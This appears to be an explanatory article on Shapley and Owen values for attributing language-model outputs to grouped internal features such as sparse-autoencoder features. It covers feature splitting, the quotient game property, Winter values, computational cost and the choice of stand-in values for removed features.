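# Owen values for groups of internal network features, and whether the resulting attributions are stable

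## What does it mean to credit an output to a network's internal features?

In machine learning, attribution means dividing responsibility for a model's output among the things that produced it and giving each a number. A lender may want to know how much an applicant's income changed a credit score. A researcher may want to know how much a language model's internal representation of Texas moved it towards the answer "Austin". Many attribution methods use rules from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a team should split what they earn together. The standard rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, extends it to teams whose members belong to groups. To use either rule inside a neural network, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a team member, and the choice is not obvious.

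### Layers, activations, neurons and heads

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, transforms them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. The numbers produced along the way are called activations, and they vary with the input while the weights stay the same.

Current language models are mostly transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step that one layer performs as

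$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to other tokens and brings in a weighted mix of information from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It expands the stream into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as turning negative numbers into zero, and then compresses the result back.

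The entries of that longer list are the neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word only for cases like this, where the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately and so makes each one a distinct unit of the computation. The entries of the residual stream are not distinct in this way, because one could rotate its coordinates, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and have a model that behaves identically.

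Researchers often ablate an internal part of a network to find out what it does. They run the network on an input, replace the part's activation with a stand-in value, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the new output with the original. Researchers disagree about which stand-in value to use.

### Why single neurons make awkward units

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and this makes them inconvenient units of credit. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron, in a small language model trained for the paper, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A score for such a neuron is hard to put into words. If the language model's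 neuron contributed 0.5 to an answer, it is unclear which concept should be credited with that 0.5.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with three colours and two neurons. Red is the activation pattern $(1, 0)$, green is $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue is $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$. These directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, but the first neuron takes a nonzero value for every colour, so it does not represent any single one. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition arise when they trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but stored additional ones along overlapping directions when they were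 rarely active. Overlap causes interference, because an active feature makes its neighbours appear faintly active too, but the network can tolerate this when features are rare because they are seldom active together.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating perfectly separate features away from the neuron axes is enough to make neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a single neuron can only be on or off and four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Whether to reject neurons as the unit of analysis is still disputed,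 and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for keeping them.

### Learned features and groups of them

The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

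Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the features, and the second penalty drives most $f_i$ to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common. A good label does not show that the network uses the feature, as Shi and colleagues note.

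A learned feature is also not the same as a concept, which Barez and colleagues define as "a distinct, reusable unit of information". When researchers enlarge the dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. For example, a feature for "bank" may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give a geometric reason to expect a concept to be spread across several features. Many concepts vary continuously, and an SAE may cover such a concept with several features, each active over only part of the range. They conclude that researchers should look for coherent groups of features rather than isolated directions.

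People who trace computations through language models already work with such groups, which they call supernodes. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* groups SAE features that tend to be active together on questions about countries, and obtains one group per country and one per relation, such as "capital of". Ablating a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying a country group together with a relation group produced the answer to the combined, counterfactual question. Grouping features by hand is slow. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) estimates that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyze a single prompt manually. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instead has a language model cluster the 50 most influential features on a prompt by meaning. On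 two-step questions about capitals, which require working out an intermediate fact first, this pipeline recovered a group for that fact on 97 of 100 prompts.

### Players, coalitions and the Shapley value

Dividing credit with game theory requires players, coalitions and a game. The players are the items that share the credit, such as inputs, neurons, attention heads, learned features or whole concepts. A coalition is any set of players treated as present while the rest are removed. The game is a rule $v$ that assigns a number to every coalition. For a neural network, $v(S)$ is the model's output, such as the probability of a particular answer, when only the players in $S$ are present, minus the output when every player is removed. The subtraction makes $v(\emptyset) = 0$, as is conventional.

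With $N$ for the set of all $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The square bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, the amount by which the output changes when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the players are added one at a time in random order. The members of $S$ can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways, and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. A player's Shapley value is therefore its average marginal contribution over all orders.

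Suppose a model has two internal features, $x$ for Texas and $c$ for "capital of", and its output is 1 (it answers "Austin") only if both are present. Then $v(\{x,c\}) = 1$ and every smaller coalition is worth 0.

| Order of arrival | Credit to x | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|
| x, then c | 0 | 1 |
| c, then x | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Whichever feature comes second completes the pair and collects everything, and averaging over the two orders gives each of them 1/2.

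The case for this rule over others rests on four axioms. Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that satisfies all four, as Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full set of players. In the example, 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.
- Symmetry: two players that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score, as $x$ and $c$ do.
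- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's score is the sum of its scores in the two. A researcher can thus score two prompts separately and add the results.
- Null player: a player that never changes the value of any coalition gets 0. A third feature, for punctuation say, would get nothing here.

These scores differ from those given by ablating one feature at a time. In the example, removing either $x$ or $c$ takes the output from 1 to 0, so ablation credits each feature with 1, for a total of 2. If the model is changed so that either feature is enough for the answer, removing only one does nothing, and ablation credits each with 0. The Shapley value of each feature is 1/2 in both models. This is a sensible division of credit, but a score of 0.5 alone isn't enough to predict whether ablating the feature would remove the answer, as in the first model, or leave it unchanged,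 as in the second.

The formula is also impractical to compute directly, because a dictionary of 4,096 features has $2^{4096}$ coalitions, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Unless the model is simple enough for a shortcut, researchers average over a limited number of random feature orders.

### Crediting inputs and crediting internal parts

Most work with Shapley values credits inputs. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), for instance, the players are the tokens of a question and an image, and the scores show how much a vision-language model relies on the question and how much on the image. (Much of this literature calls such inputs "features", but they are different from the learned features of an SAE.) In *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare input attribution with methods that credit training examples and methods that credit model components,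 and argue that all three rely on much the same techniques. However, the three measure different things. An input score can show that the word "Dallas" mattered to the answer "Austin" without showing whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) treats a network's internal components as the players. These are the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3, where a filter is roughly an image network's counterpart of a neuron. Ghorbani and Zou removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images. The game's value was the network's accuracy over many images, so each score describes a filter's contribution to the network's general performance, not to any one prediction. They rejected the shortcut of treating the neurons of one layer as inputs to the rest of the network, because it leaves out interactions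 between neurons in different layers.

The sum of SAE features only approximates the original activation, and the reconstruction error belongs to no player. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) handled this in their ablations by comparing each edited run with a run in which the activations pass through the SAE unedited, so that reconstruction error is not mistaken for a feature's effect. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) links internal and input scores by first scoring SAE features and then carrying those scores back to the input tokens.

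### Stability and faithfulness

Suppose someone groups a model's features into concepts and reports that the concept "Texas" contributed 0.5 to an answer. That score is stable if small changes to what went into it leave it roughly the same, and faithful if it predicts what the model does when somebody alters the concept. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a method that gave every concept the same score regardless of the model would be perfectly stable but worthless. Methods can also agree with each other without being faithful. Xie and Al-Moubayed scored SAE features in a small language model with Shapley values and two gradient-based methods. The methods ranked the features similarly, but their rankings were a poor match for the measured effects of changing those features.

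Researchers have computed Owen values for inputs and Shapley values for internal parts, but nobody appears to have published a study of Owen values for groups of internal features. Evidence on whether such scores are stable therefore has to come from these two related lines of work. The word "stable" is also unclear until we specify what is allowed to change, and there are at least six possibilities.

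- The input. Someone rewords the prompt slightly. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports a mismatch between how much an edit changes the meaning of a text for a human reader and how much it changes the set of active SAE features, so the list of players with anything to contribute can shift more than the meaning does.
- The reference data, meaning the examples from which the stand-in values for removed players come. An average over news articles and an average over computer code define different games on the same model.
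- The sampling. Two runs draw different random orders and return different estimates. On a network with 2,976 filters, Ghorbani and Zou found that plain sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples, and they designed an adaptive scheme that needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters.
- The trained model. Developers fine-tune it, or train it again from another random starting point, and its internal representations may come out differently.
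- The feature dictionary. The model stays fixed but somebody trains a new SAE on it. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features stay the same from one random seed to another, although frequent and semantically clear ones hold up better.
- The partition, which is the complete division of the players into groups. One analyst puts the features for Dallas and Texas together under "places in Texas" and another keeps them apart. Shapley values for the individual features ignore this decision, whereas Owen values depend on it.

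## How does the Owen value divide credit when features come in groups?

Feature splitting is a problem for the Shapley value because it can change a feature's credit even when the model stays the same. In the earlier example, a model answers "Austin" only if its Texas feature $x$ and its "capital of" feature $c$ are both present, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Suppose a researcher trains a larger SAE on the same model, and $x$ splits into two copies, $a$ and $b$, either of which can replace $x$. The output is now 1 if $c$ and at least one copy are present, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of $c$ rises to 2/3, while $a$ and $b$ get 1/6 each.

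The Shapley value of $c$ rises because $c$ now receives the full credit whenever at least one copy arrives before it, which happens in four of the six orders. With $k$ copies, $c$ arrives first with probability $1/(k+1)$ and receives the credit otherwise, so its Shapley value is $k/(k+1)$. If $x$ splits into nine copies, $c$ gets 0.9 and the copies share the remaining 0.1. Real features seldom split into perfect copies, but the example shows how the size of a dictionary can change the score of a feature that did not split.

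### Orders that keep groups together

Owen's 1977 construction starts from a partition of the players into groups, which game theorists call a priori unions because the analyst fixes them before dividing any credit. A player's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. If the groups are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c\}$, this rules out $a, c, b$ and $b, c, a$, leaving four of the six possible orders.

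| Order of arrival | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The score of $c$ returns to 1/2, its value before the split, and the two copies share the other half. Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, obtains the same numbers for an image classifier with two substitutable input features, and argues that the grouped scores are a better match for how such a model works than the Shapley values are. The argument assumes that $a$ and $b$ belong in the same group.

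For larger games it is easier to work with coalitions than with orders. Let the partition consist of $m$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_m$, with $M = \{1, \dots, m\}$, and let player $i$ belong to group $B_k$, which has $b$ members. The Owen value of $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \sum_{R \subseteq M \setminus \{k\}} \; \sum_{T \subseteq B_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{|T|!\,(b-|T|-1)!}{b!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T)\bigr],$$

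where $Q_R$ contains all the players in the groups that $R$ lists. The outer sum runs over the sets of other groups that could arrive before $B_k$, and the inner sum runs over the fellow members that could arrive before $i$. The two fractions are the probabilities of these events in a random order that keeps groups together. Both have the same form as the weight in the Shapley formula, once with groups as the things in order and once with the members of a single group.

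When feature $a$ arrives, the other group $\{c\}$ has already arrived with probability 1/2, and $b$ has also arrived with probability 1/2. Feature $a$ changes the output only if $c$ has arrived and $b$ has not, so its Owen value is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac14$, as in the table.

The Owen value reduces to the Shapley value if each player forms its own group or if all players form one group. In both cases, every order is allowed because no outsider can come between members of the same group. The two values can differ only for partitions between these extremes.

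### A Shapley value inside another

Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe a second way to compute the same numbers, in which the Shapley value first divides the total among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. The second step can't simply use the original game restricted to the group's members. In the example, $a$ and $b$ are worth nothing without $c$, so a game between only those two would give no basis for dividing the group's 1/2.

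The Owen value divides a group's credit among its members according to how much the group would have obtained without some of them. For any subset $T$ of group $B_k$, let $w_k(T)$ be the group's Shapley value in the game among groups when only its members in $T$ take part. The Owen value of member $i$ is its Shapley value in the game $w_k$. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) therefore calls Owen values "Shapley values of Shapley values."

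In the example, $w(\{a\})$, $w(\{b\})$ and $w(\{a,b\})$ are all 1/2, because one copy is enough to give the group the same credit as $c$. Whichever copy joins first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1/4.

The two constructions agree because $v(Q_R)$ cancels. When $B_k$ takes part with only the members in $T$, its marginal contribution to the earlier groups is $v(Q_R \cup T) - v(Q_R)$. With $i$ added, it is $v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R)$. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the bracket in the double sum. The outer weights come from the Shapley value between groups and the inner weights from the Shapley value within the group.

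### Members' scores add up to the group's score

If we report scores for both concepts and features, we want the two levels to agree. The natural score for a concept is its Shapley value in the quotient game, where each group is a single player and a set of groups $R$ is worth $v(Q_R)$. A rule has the quotient game property if the scores of a group's members always add up to the group's score in that game.

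The Owen value has this property, and the proof is short. Take any order that keeps groups together, and let $Q$ be the set of players who arrive before group $B_k$. If the members then arrive as $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_b$, their marginal contributions are

$$v(Q \cup \{i_1\}) - v(Q), \quad v(Q \cup \{i_1, i_2\}) - v(Q \cup \{i_1\}), \quad \dots$$

Each new term subtracts what the one before it added, so the sum is $v(Q \cup B_k) - v(Q)$, the marginal contribution of the whole group in the quotient game. All orders of the groups are equally likely, so averaging this contribution over them gives the group's Shapley value in that game. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, credit Eyal Winter with verifying this identity in 1992.

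The plain Shapley value lacks this property. In the example, the scores of $a$ and $b$ add up to 1/3, but the group $\{a,b\}$ gets 1/2 in a quotient game against $c$. The proof fails for the order $a, c, b$, because $c$ arrives between the two copies and receives the credit, so the terms for $a$ and $b$ no longer telescope.

Sussek and Heindorf used Owen values to score the inputs of neural networks that make predictions from a stream of timestamped events, such as edits to Wikipedia pages. They wanted to score both events and the parts of each event, but the Shapley values of the parts do not, in general, add up to the Shapley value of the event. They therefore made each event a group and gave its parts Owen values. The scores for the parts exposed a fault in how a common implementation of one of these networks reads timestamps.

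### Axioms

Owen justified his value as Shapley did, by showing that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of axioms. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005) restate Owen's five axioms in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom are the same as for the Shapley value, and two new axioms replace symmetry.

- Symmetry within groups: two members of the same group who make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score.
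- Symmetry between groups: two groups that make the same difference in the quotient game get the same total.

Symmetric players in different groups can therefore receive different credit. Suppose the model needs all three of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The three are symmetric, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. With groups $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c\}$, however, the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and $c$ gets more only because it is alone in its group.

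These Owen values are the same as in the split example, where either copy was enough, although the Shapley values differ between the two models (1/3 each in one, and 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 in the other). The Owen values match because symmetry between groups applies regardless of their size. This is an advantage if the number of features per concept is an accident of SAE training. It is harder to defend if a group contains several distinct steps of a calculation, all of which the model needs.

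Game theorists have looked for more convincing axioms. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya object that additivity is mathematically elegant but expresses no idea of fairness. They replace additivity and the null player axiom with marginality, which requires a player's score to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, and prove that the Owen value is still the only rule that satisfies the axioms. He et al. instead weaken symmetry between groups, requiring two groups to receive equal totals only if every member of each group is useless without every member of the other. To compensate for this weaker requirement, they add an axiom about when scores must stay the same from one game to another. These results all take the partition as given, so they offer little help in judging whether a partition of a neural network's features is sensible.

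### When grouping changes the scores

Writing the Owen value in terms of Harsanyi dividends shows where it departs from the Shapley value. Each coalition $T$ in a game has a dividend $\lambda_T$, which is the worth of $T$ minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. In the split example, $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ each have a dividend of 1. The full set $\{a,b,c\}$ is worth only 1, so its dividend must be $-1$, which corrects for counting the same answer twice.

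The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of $T$. The Owen value divides it equally among the groups represented in $T$, and then equally among each group's members in $T$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\lambda_T}{|T|}, \qquad \mathrm{Ow}_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\lambda_T}{m_T \, |B_k \cap T|},$$

where $m_T$ is the number of groups with a member in $T$. For $c$, the Shapley value is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, and the Owen value is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$.

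The Shapley and Owen values split the dividend of $T$ in the same way if all members of $T$ belong to one group. They also agree if $T$ is a pair of features from different groups, since each feature gets half. They disagree only when $T$ has three or more features and contains unequal numbers from different groups. A model with no interactions among three or more features therefore has identical Shapley and Owen values under any grouping.

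This helps to explain simulation results from Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021). Their paper, *groupShapley*, compares the Shapley value of a whole group of model inputs with the sum of its members' Shapley values. They proved that the two are equal if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They then broke these conditions in models with ten inputs, divided into three or five groups. Adding products of inputs from different groups to a linear model produced no noticeable gap between the two values, as expected from the dividends for interactions between pairs. Correlation between the inputs did produce a gap, which was wider with three groups than with five. With the correlation within groups fixed at 0.87, the gap stayed small as long as the correlation between groups was low.

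Jullum and colleagues found a large gap even for independent inputs in a non-linear model with interactions across groups. The exact gap should be zero, because every interaction in that model involves only two inputs. Sampling error is the most likely explanation, since they estimated each expected output from 1,000 random samples.

### Other ways to score a group

The simplest alternative, groupShapley, gives each group its Shapley value in the quotient game and does not score the individual members. By the quotient game property, each group's score equals the sum of its members' Owen values, but it takes far less computation. With 50 features in five groups, the number of terms in the Shapley formula falls from $2^{49}$ to $2^4$, a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

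Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, in *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, applied the method to a model that predicts inflammatory bowel disease from gene activity. They sorted 22,283 genes into 50 established gene sets and scored the 23 sets that the fitted model used. An exact calculation was impractical even for 23 sets, so they sampled 5,000 combinations of sets. They point out that there is no general method for recovering the scores of single features from group scores. Splitting each group's score among its features with a further round of Shapley values does give single-feature scores, called Owen values.

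Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power* that a high group score can have more than one cause. The members may produce a strong effect only when they act together, or the group may contain several features that are important on their own. Member scores do not fully show which explanation is correct, since the Owen values were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 both when either copy was enough and when the model needed all three features.

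Several other rules score the members of groups. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, show that many of them share the two-step form of the Owen value and differ in what they use at each step. The Banzhaf–Owen value uses the Banzhaf value at both. This is a relative of the Shapley value that gives every coalition the same weight, so its scores need not add up to the total. The symmetric Banzhaf value uses Banzhaf between groups and Shapley within them. Yoshio Kamijo's two-step Shapley value starts from each member's Shapley value in a game that the group plays alone, and then divides the rest of the group's score equally:

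$$\mathrm{TSh}_i = \phi_i(B_k, v) + \frac{1}{b}\bigl[\phi_k(M, v^{\mathcal{B}}) - v(B_k)\bigr].$$

Here $\phi_i(B_k, v)$ is the member's Shapley value in the group's own game, and $\phi_k(M, v^{\mathcal{B}})$ is the group's Shapley value in the quotient game.

In the example with two copies, all three of these rules give the same scores as the Owen value. Two small changes to the example make the scores differ. In the first model below, $x$ is split into three copies that form one group. In the second, $x$ is a single feature again but shares a group with a feature $u$ that never affects the output.

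| Rule | Three copies: each copy | Three copies: c | Idle member: x | Idle member: u | Idle member: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/12 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Owen | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf–Owen | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Symmetric Banzhaf | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two-step Shapley | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The Banzhaf–Owen scores of the three copies add up to 3/8, not to the group's 1/2, so this rule lacks the quotient game property. The symmetric Banzhaf value has this property, but with three or more groups the group totals need not add up to the model's output. Kamijo's rule is practical because the group scores are computed only once and can be reused for every member, but it gives a quarter of the credit to a feature that does nothing. Somebody who groups SAE features by their labels will probably include some that the model does not use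 on a given prompt, and crediting those features would be misleading.

### Groups within groups

Concepts often nest inside broader ones. For example, copies of a Texas feature might belong to a group for Texas, which belongs to a group for places. In 1989 Winter extended the Owen value to such hierarchies, which game theorists call level structures. His value averages each feature's marginal contribution over the orders that keep groups together at every level. The axioms are much the same as Owen's, except that symmetry between groups applies only to groups within the same larger group.

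A second level of grouping can change the scores. Suppose the answer requires $c$, a Dallas feature $d$, and at least one of the Texas copies $a$ and $b$. If the groups are $\{a,b,d\}$ and $\{c\}$, then $c$ gets 1/2, $d$ gets 1/3, and the copies get 1/12 each. The copies together get half as much as $d$, although the answer depends equally on Texas and Dallas. If $a$ and $b$ also form a subgroup, $d$ gets 1/4 and the copies get 1/8 each. With one level of grouping, splitting a feature into copies doesn't affect the scores of other groups, but it can still affect other features in the same group unless the copies have their own subgroup.

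Many people who have computed "Owen values" for a machine learning model have computed a version of Winter's value. The usual tool is PartitionExplainer, part of the open-source library SHAP. SHAP's documentation describes it as computing Shapley values recursively through a hierarchy of input features, which "results in the Owen values from game theory". Fulop points out that the result is a special case of the Winter value, in which every group divides into exactly two. A SHAP notebook, *Simple California Demo 2.0*, now also distinguishes between Owen values for a single level of groups and Winter values for nested groups.

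Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write out the recursion. Let $Q$ be the set of players already present, and let $T$ be a block that divides into $T_1$, which contains player $i$, and $T_2$, which does not. Then

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1).$$

The calculation starts with no players present and all of them in one block. Each time it splits a block, the half without player $i$ is either present or absent, with equal probability, and the calculation continues inside the half with $i$. When it reaches a block that it does not split, it shares the marginal contribution of the whole block equally among the members.

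For a balanced tree with $h$ levels of division, this takes on the order of $4^h$ evaluations of the model. Rashid and colleagues call this growth exponential, while it is described as quadratic in the SHAP documentation. Both are right, because the growth is exponential in $h$ but quadratic in the number of features $n$. A balanced tree with $n$ features has $h = \log_2 n$ levels, so $4^h = n^2$. For 1,024 features, that is about a million evaluations.

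This is still too many evaluations for most images or long texts, so in practice the software sets a limit. It repeatedly divides the block with the largest total score until it reaches that limit. Any block still undivided keeps the equal split, so an idle feature in it gets credit that belongs to its neighbours, much as under Kamijo's rule. Rashid and colleagues, who apply the recursion to regions of an image, use limits of 100 to 1,000 evaluations.

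The binary tree also forces an analyst to pair off four features in a group, even when there is no reason to pair them. Fulop wrote an exact implementation that accepts any number of branches and tried it on a model that predicts Californian house prices from eight inputs. The Winter values were close to the exact Shapley values for most of the 100 cases he plotted, so grouping need not change the scores much in a model where few features can substitute for one another.

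### How much computation it takes

The Owen value takes less computation than the Shapley value because it leaves out most coalitions. With 20 features in five groups of four, the Shapley formula has $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ marginal contributions for each feature. The Owen formula has $2^4 \times 2^3 = 128$, because each of the four other groups is either included whole or left out, and each of the three other features in the same group is either included or left out.

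The features can also share evaluations. Owen values use only coalitions in which at most one group is partly present. There are 1,152 of these, counting the empty set, whereas the Shapley values of all 20 features require 1,048,576.

The saving isn't enough for a whole SAE. With a dictionary of 4,096 features in 64 groups of 64, each feature would still have $2^{126}$ marginal contributions. But only a small fraction of the features are active on any one prompt, and features that make no difference to any coalition can be left out, because removing a null player doesn't change any other player's Owen value. Inactive features are null players if removed features are replaced with zero, since their value is already zero. For 50 features in ten groups of five, an exact calculation requires evaluating about 155,000 coalitions. That is feasible with a small language model, but a lot of runs of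 a large one for a single prompt.

Beyond that, researchers have to sample. The most direct method is to shuffle the groups, shuffle the members within each group, add the features one at a time in that order, and average their marginal contributions over many repetitions. Sussek and Heindorf use the two-step form instead. To score the parts of one event, they sample $k$ combinations of the other events and $l$ combinations of the event's own parts, and run the network on every pairing. Averaging over the $k$ combinations estimates the event's Shapley value for each of the $l$ sets of parts. A standard Shapley estimator then divides the credit among the parts. The number of runs grows with $k \times l$ rather than exponentially with the number of events and parts, but both steps introduce sampling error.

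Owen sampling, which Ramin Okhrati and Aldo Lipani named in 2021, estimates ordinary Shapley values, not Owen values, and involves no groups. It builds on a different idea of Owen's, the multilinear extension of a game. To score a player, it includes every other player independently with probability $q$, computes the player's expected marginal contribution, and averages this over all $q$ from 0 to 1. The exact average is the Shapley value. *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (Pollmann and Staudacher, 2026) shows that the published sampling procedure is biased and proposes unbiased replacements.

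## What should stand in for a feature that has been removed?

Computing Shapley or Owen values requires knowing what each coalition of features is worth, but most models can't run with part of their input missing. A credit-scoring model that expects an age, an income and a postcode needs all three. To find out what income is worth on its own, an analyst has to fill in something for age and postcode, and the resulting attributions depend on what they fill in.

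Researchers have argued since 2019 about what should replace a removed feature. Their dispute is about a model's inputs, but anyone who ablates a neuron or a learned feature has to make a similar choice.

### Three ways to remove a feature

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input we want to explain, and $S$ a coalition. We write $x_S$ for the values of the features in $S$ and $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$.

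The simplest option is a fixed baseline. The analyst picks one reference input $x'$, such as all zeros or the average customer, and copies the missing values from it:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}) - f(x').$$

The scores then explain how $x$ differs from that baseline, so they change when the baseline does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ with the input $(1,1)$. Against a baseline of $(0,0)$, each feature gets 1/2. Against $(1,0)$, $x_2$ gets 1 and $x_1$ gets 0, because only $x_2$ differs from its baseline value. This dependence can be useful. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests that a lender explaining a refusal could set the baseline age to the applicant's own, so that only things the applicant can change get credit.

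If no single baseline stands out, the analyst can average over many. Let $X$ be a random row of some reference data. The marginal game is

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\bigr].$$

Here the stand-in values don't depend on the values in $x_S$. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the Shapley values of this game are an average of fixed-baseline Shapley values, using each row of the data as a baseline. The result follows from additivity, so it holds for Owen values too.

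Marginal removal has two versions. The usual one takes all the missing values from the same row, so they remain consistent with each other. The other draws each missing value separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the two can disagree. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and the model multiplies them. Its average output is 1/2 over whole rows but 1/4 over separate draws, so the scores for the input $(1,1)$ add up to 1/2 in the first version and 3/4 in the second.

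The third option is the conditional game:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\bigr].$$

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) explains the difference between marginal and conditional removal with a table of data. Marginal removal uses every row and overwrites the columns in $S$ with the values from $x$. Conditional removal uses only the rows that already match $x$ in those columns. Suppose a model reads a person's age and whether they have a driving licence, and we want to know what an age of 15 contributes alone. Marginal removal draws the licence entry from people of all ages, so some of the resulting rows describe fifteen-year-olds with licences, whereas conditional removal draws it only from other fifteen-year-olds.

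The marginal and conditional games are identical if the features are independent, because the distribution of $X_{\bar S}$ given $X_S = x_S$ is then the same as the marginal distribution of $X_{\bar S}$. Both expectations therefore average the same function over the same distribution.

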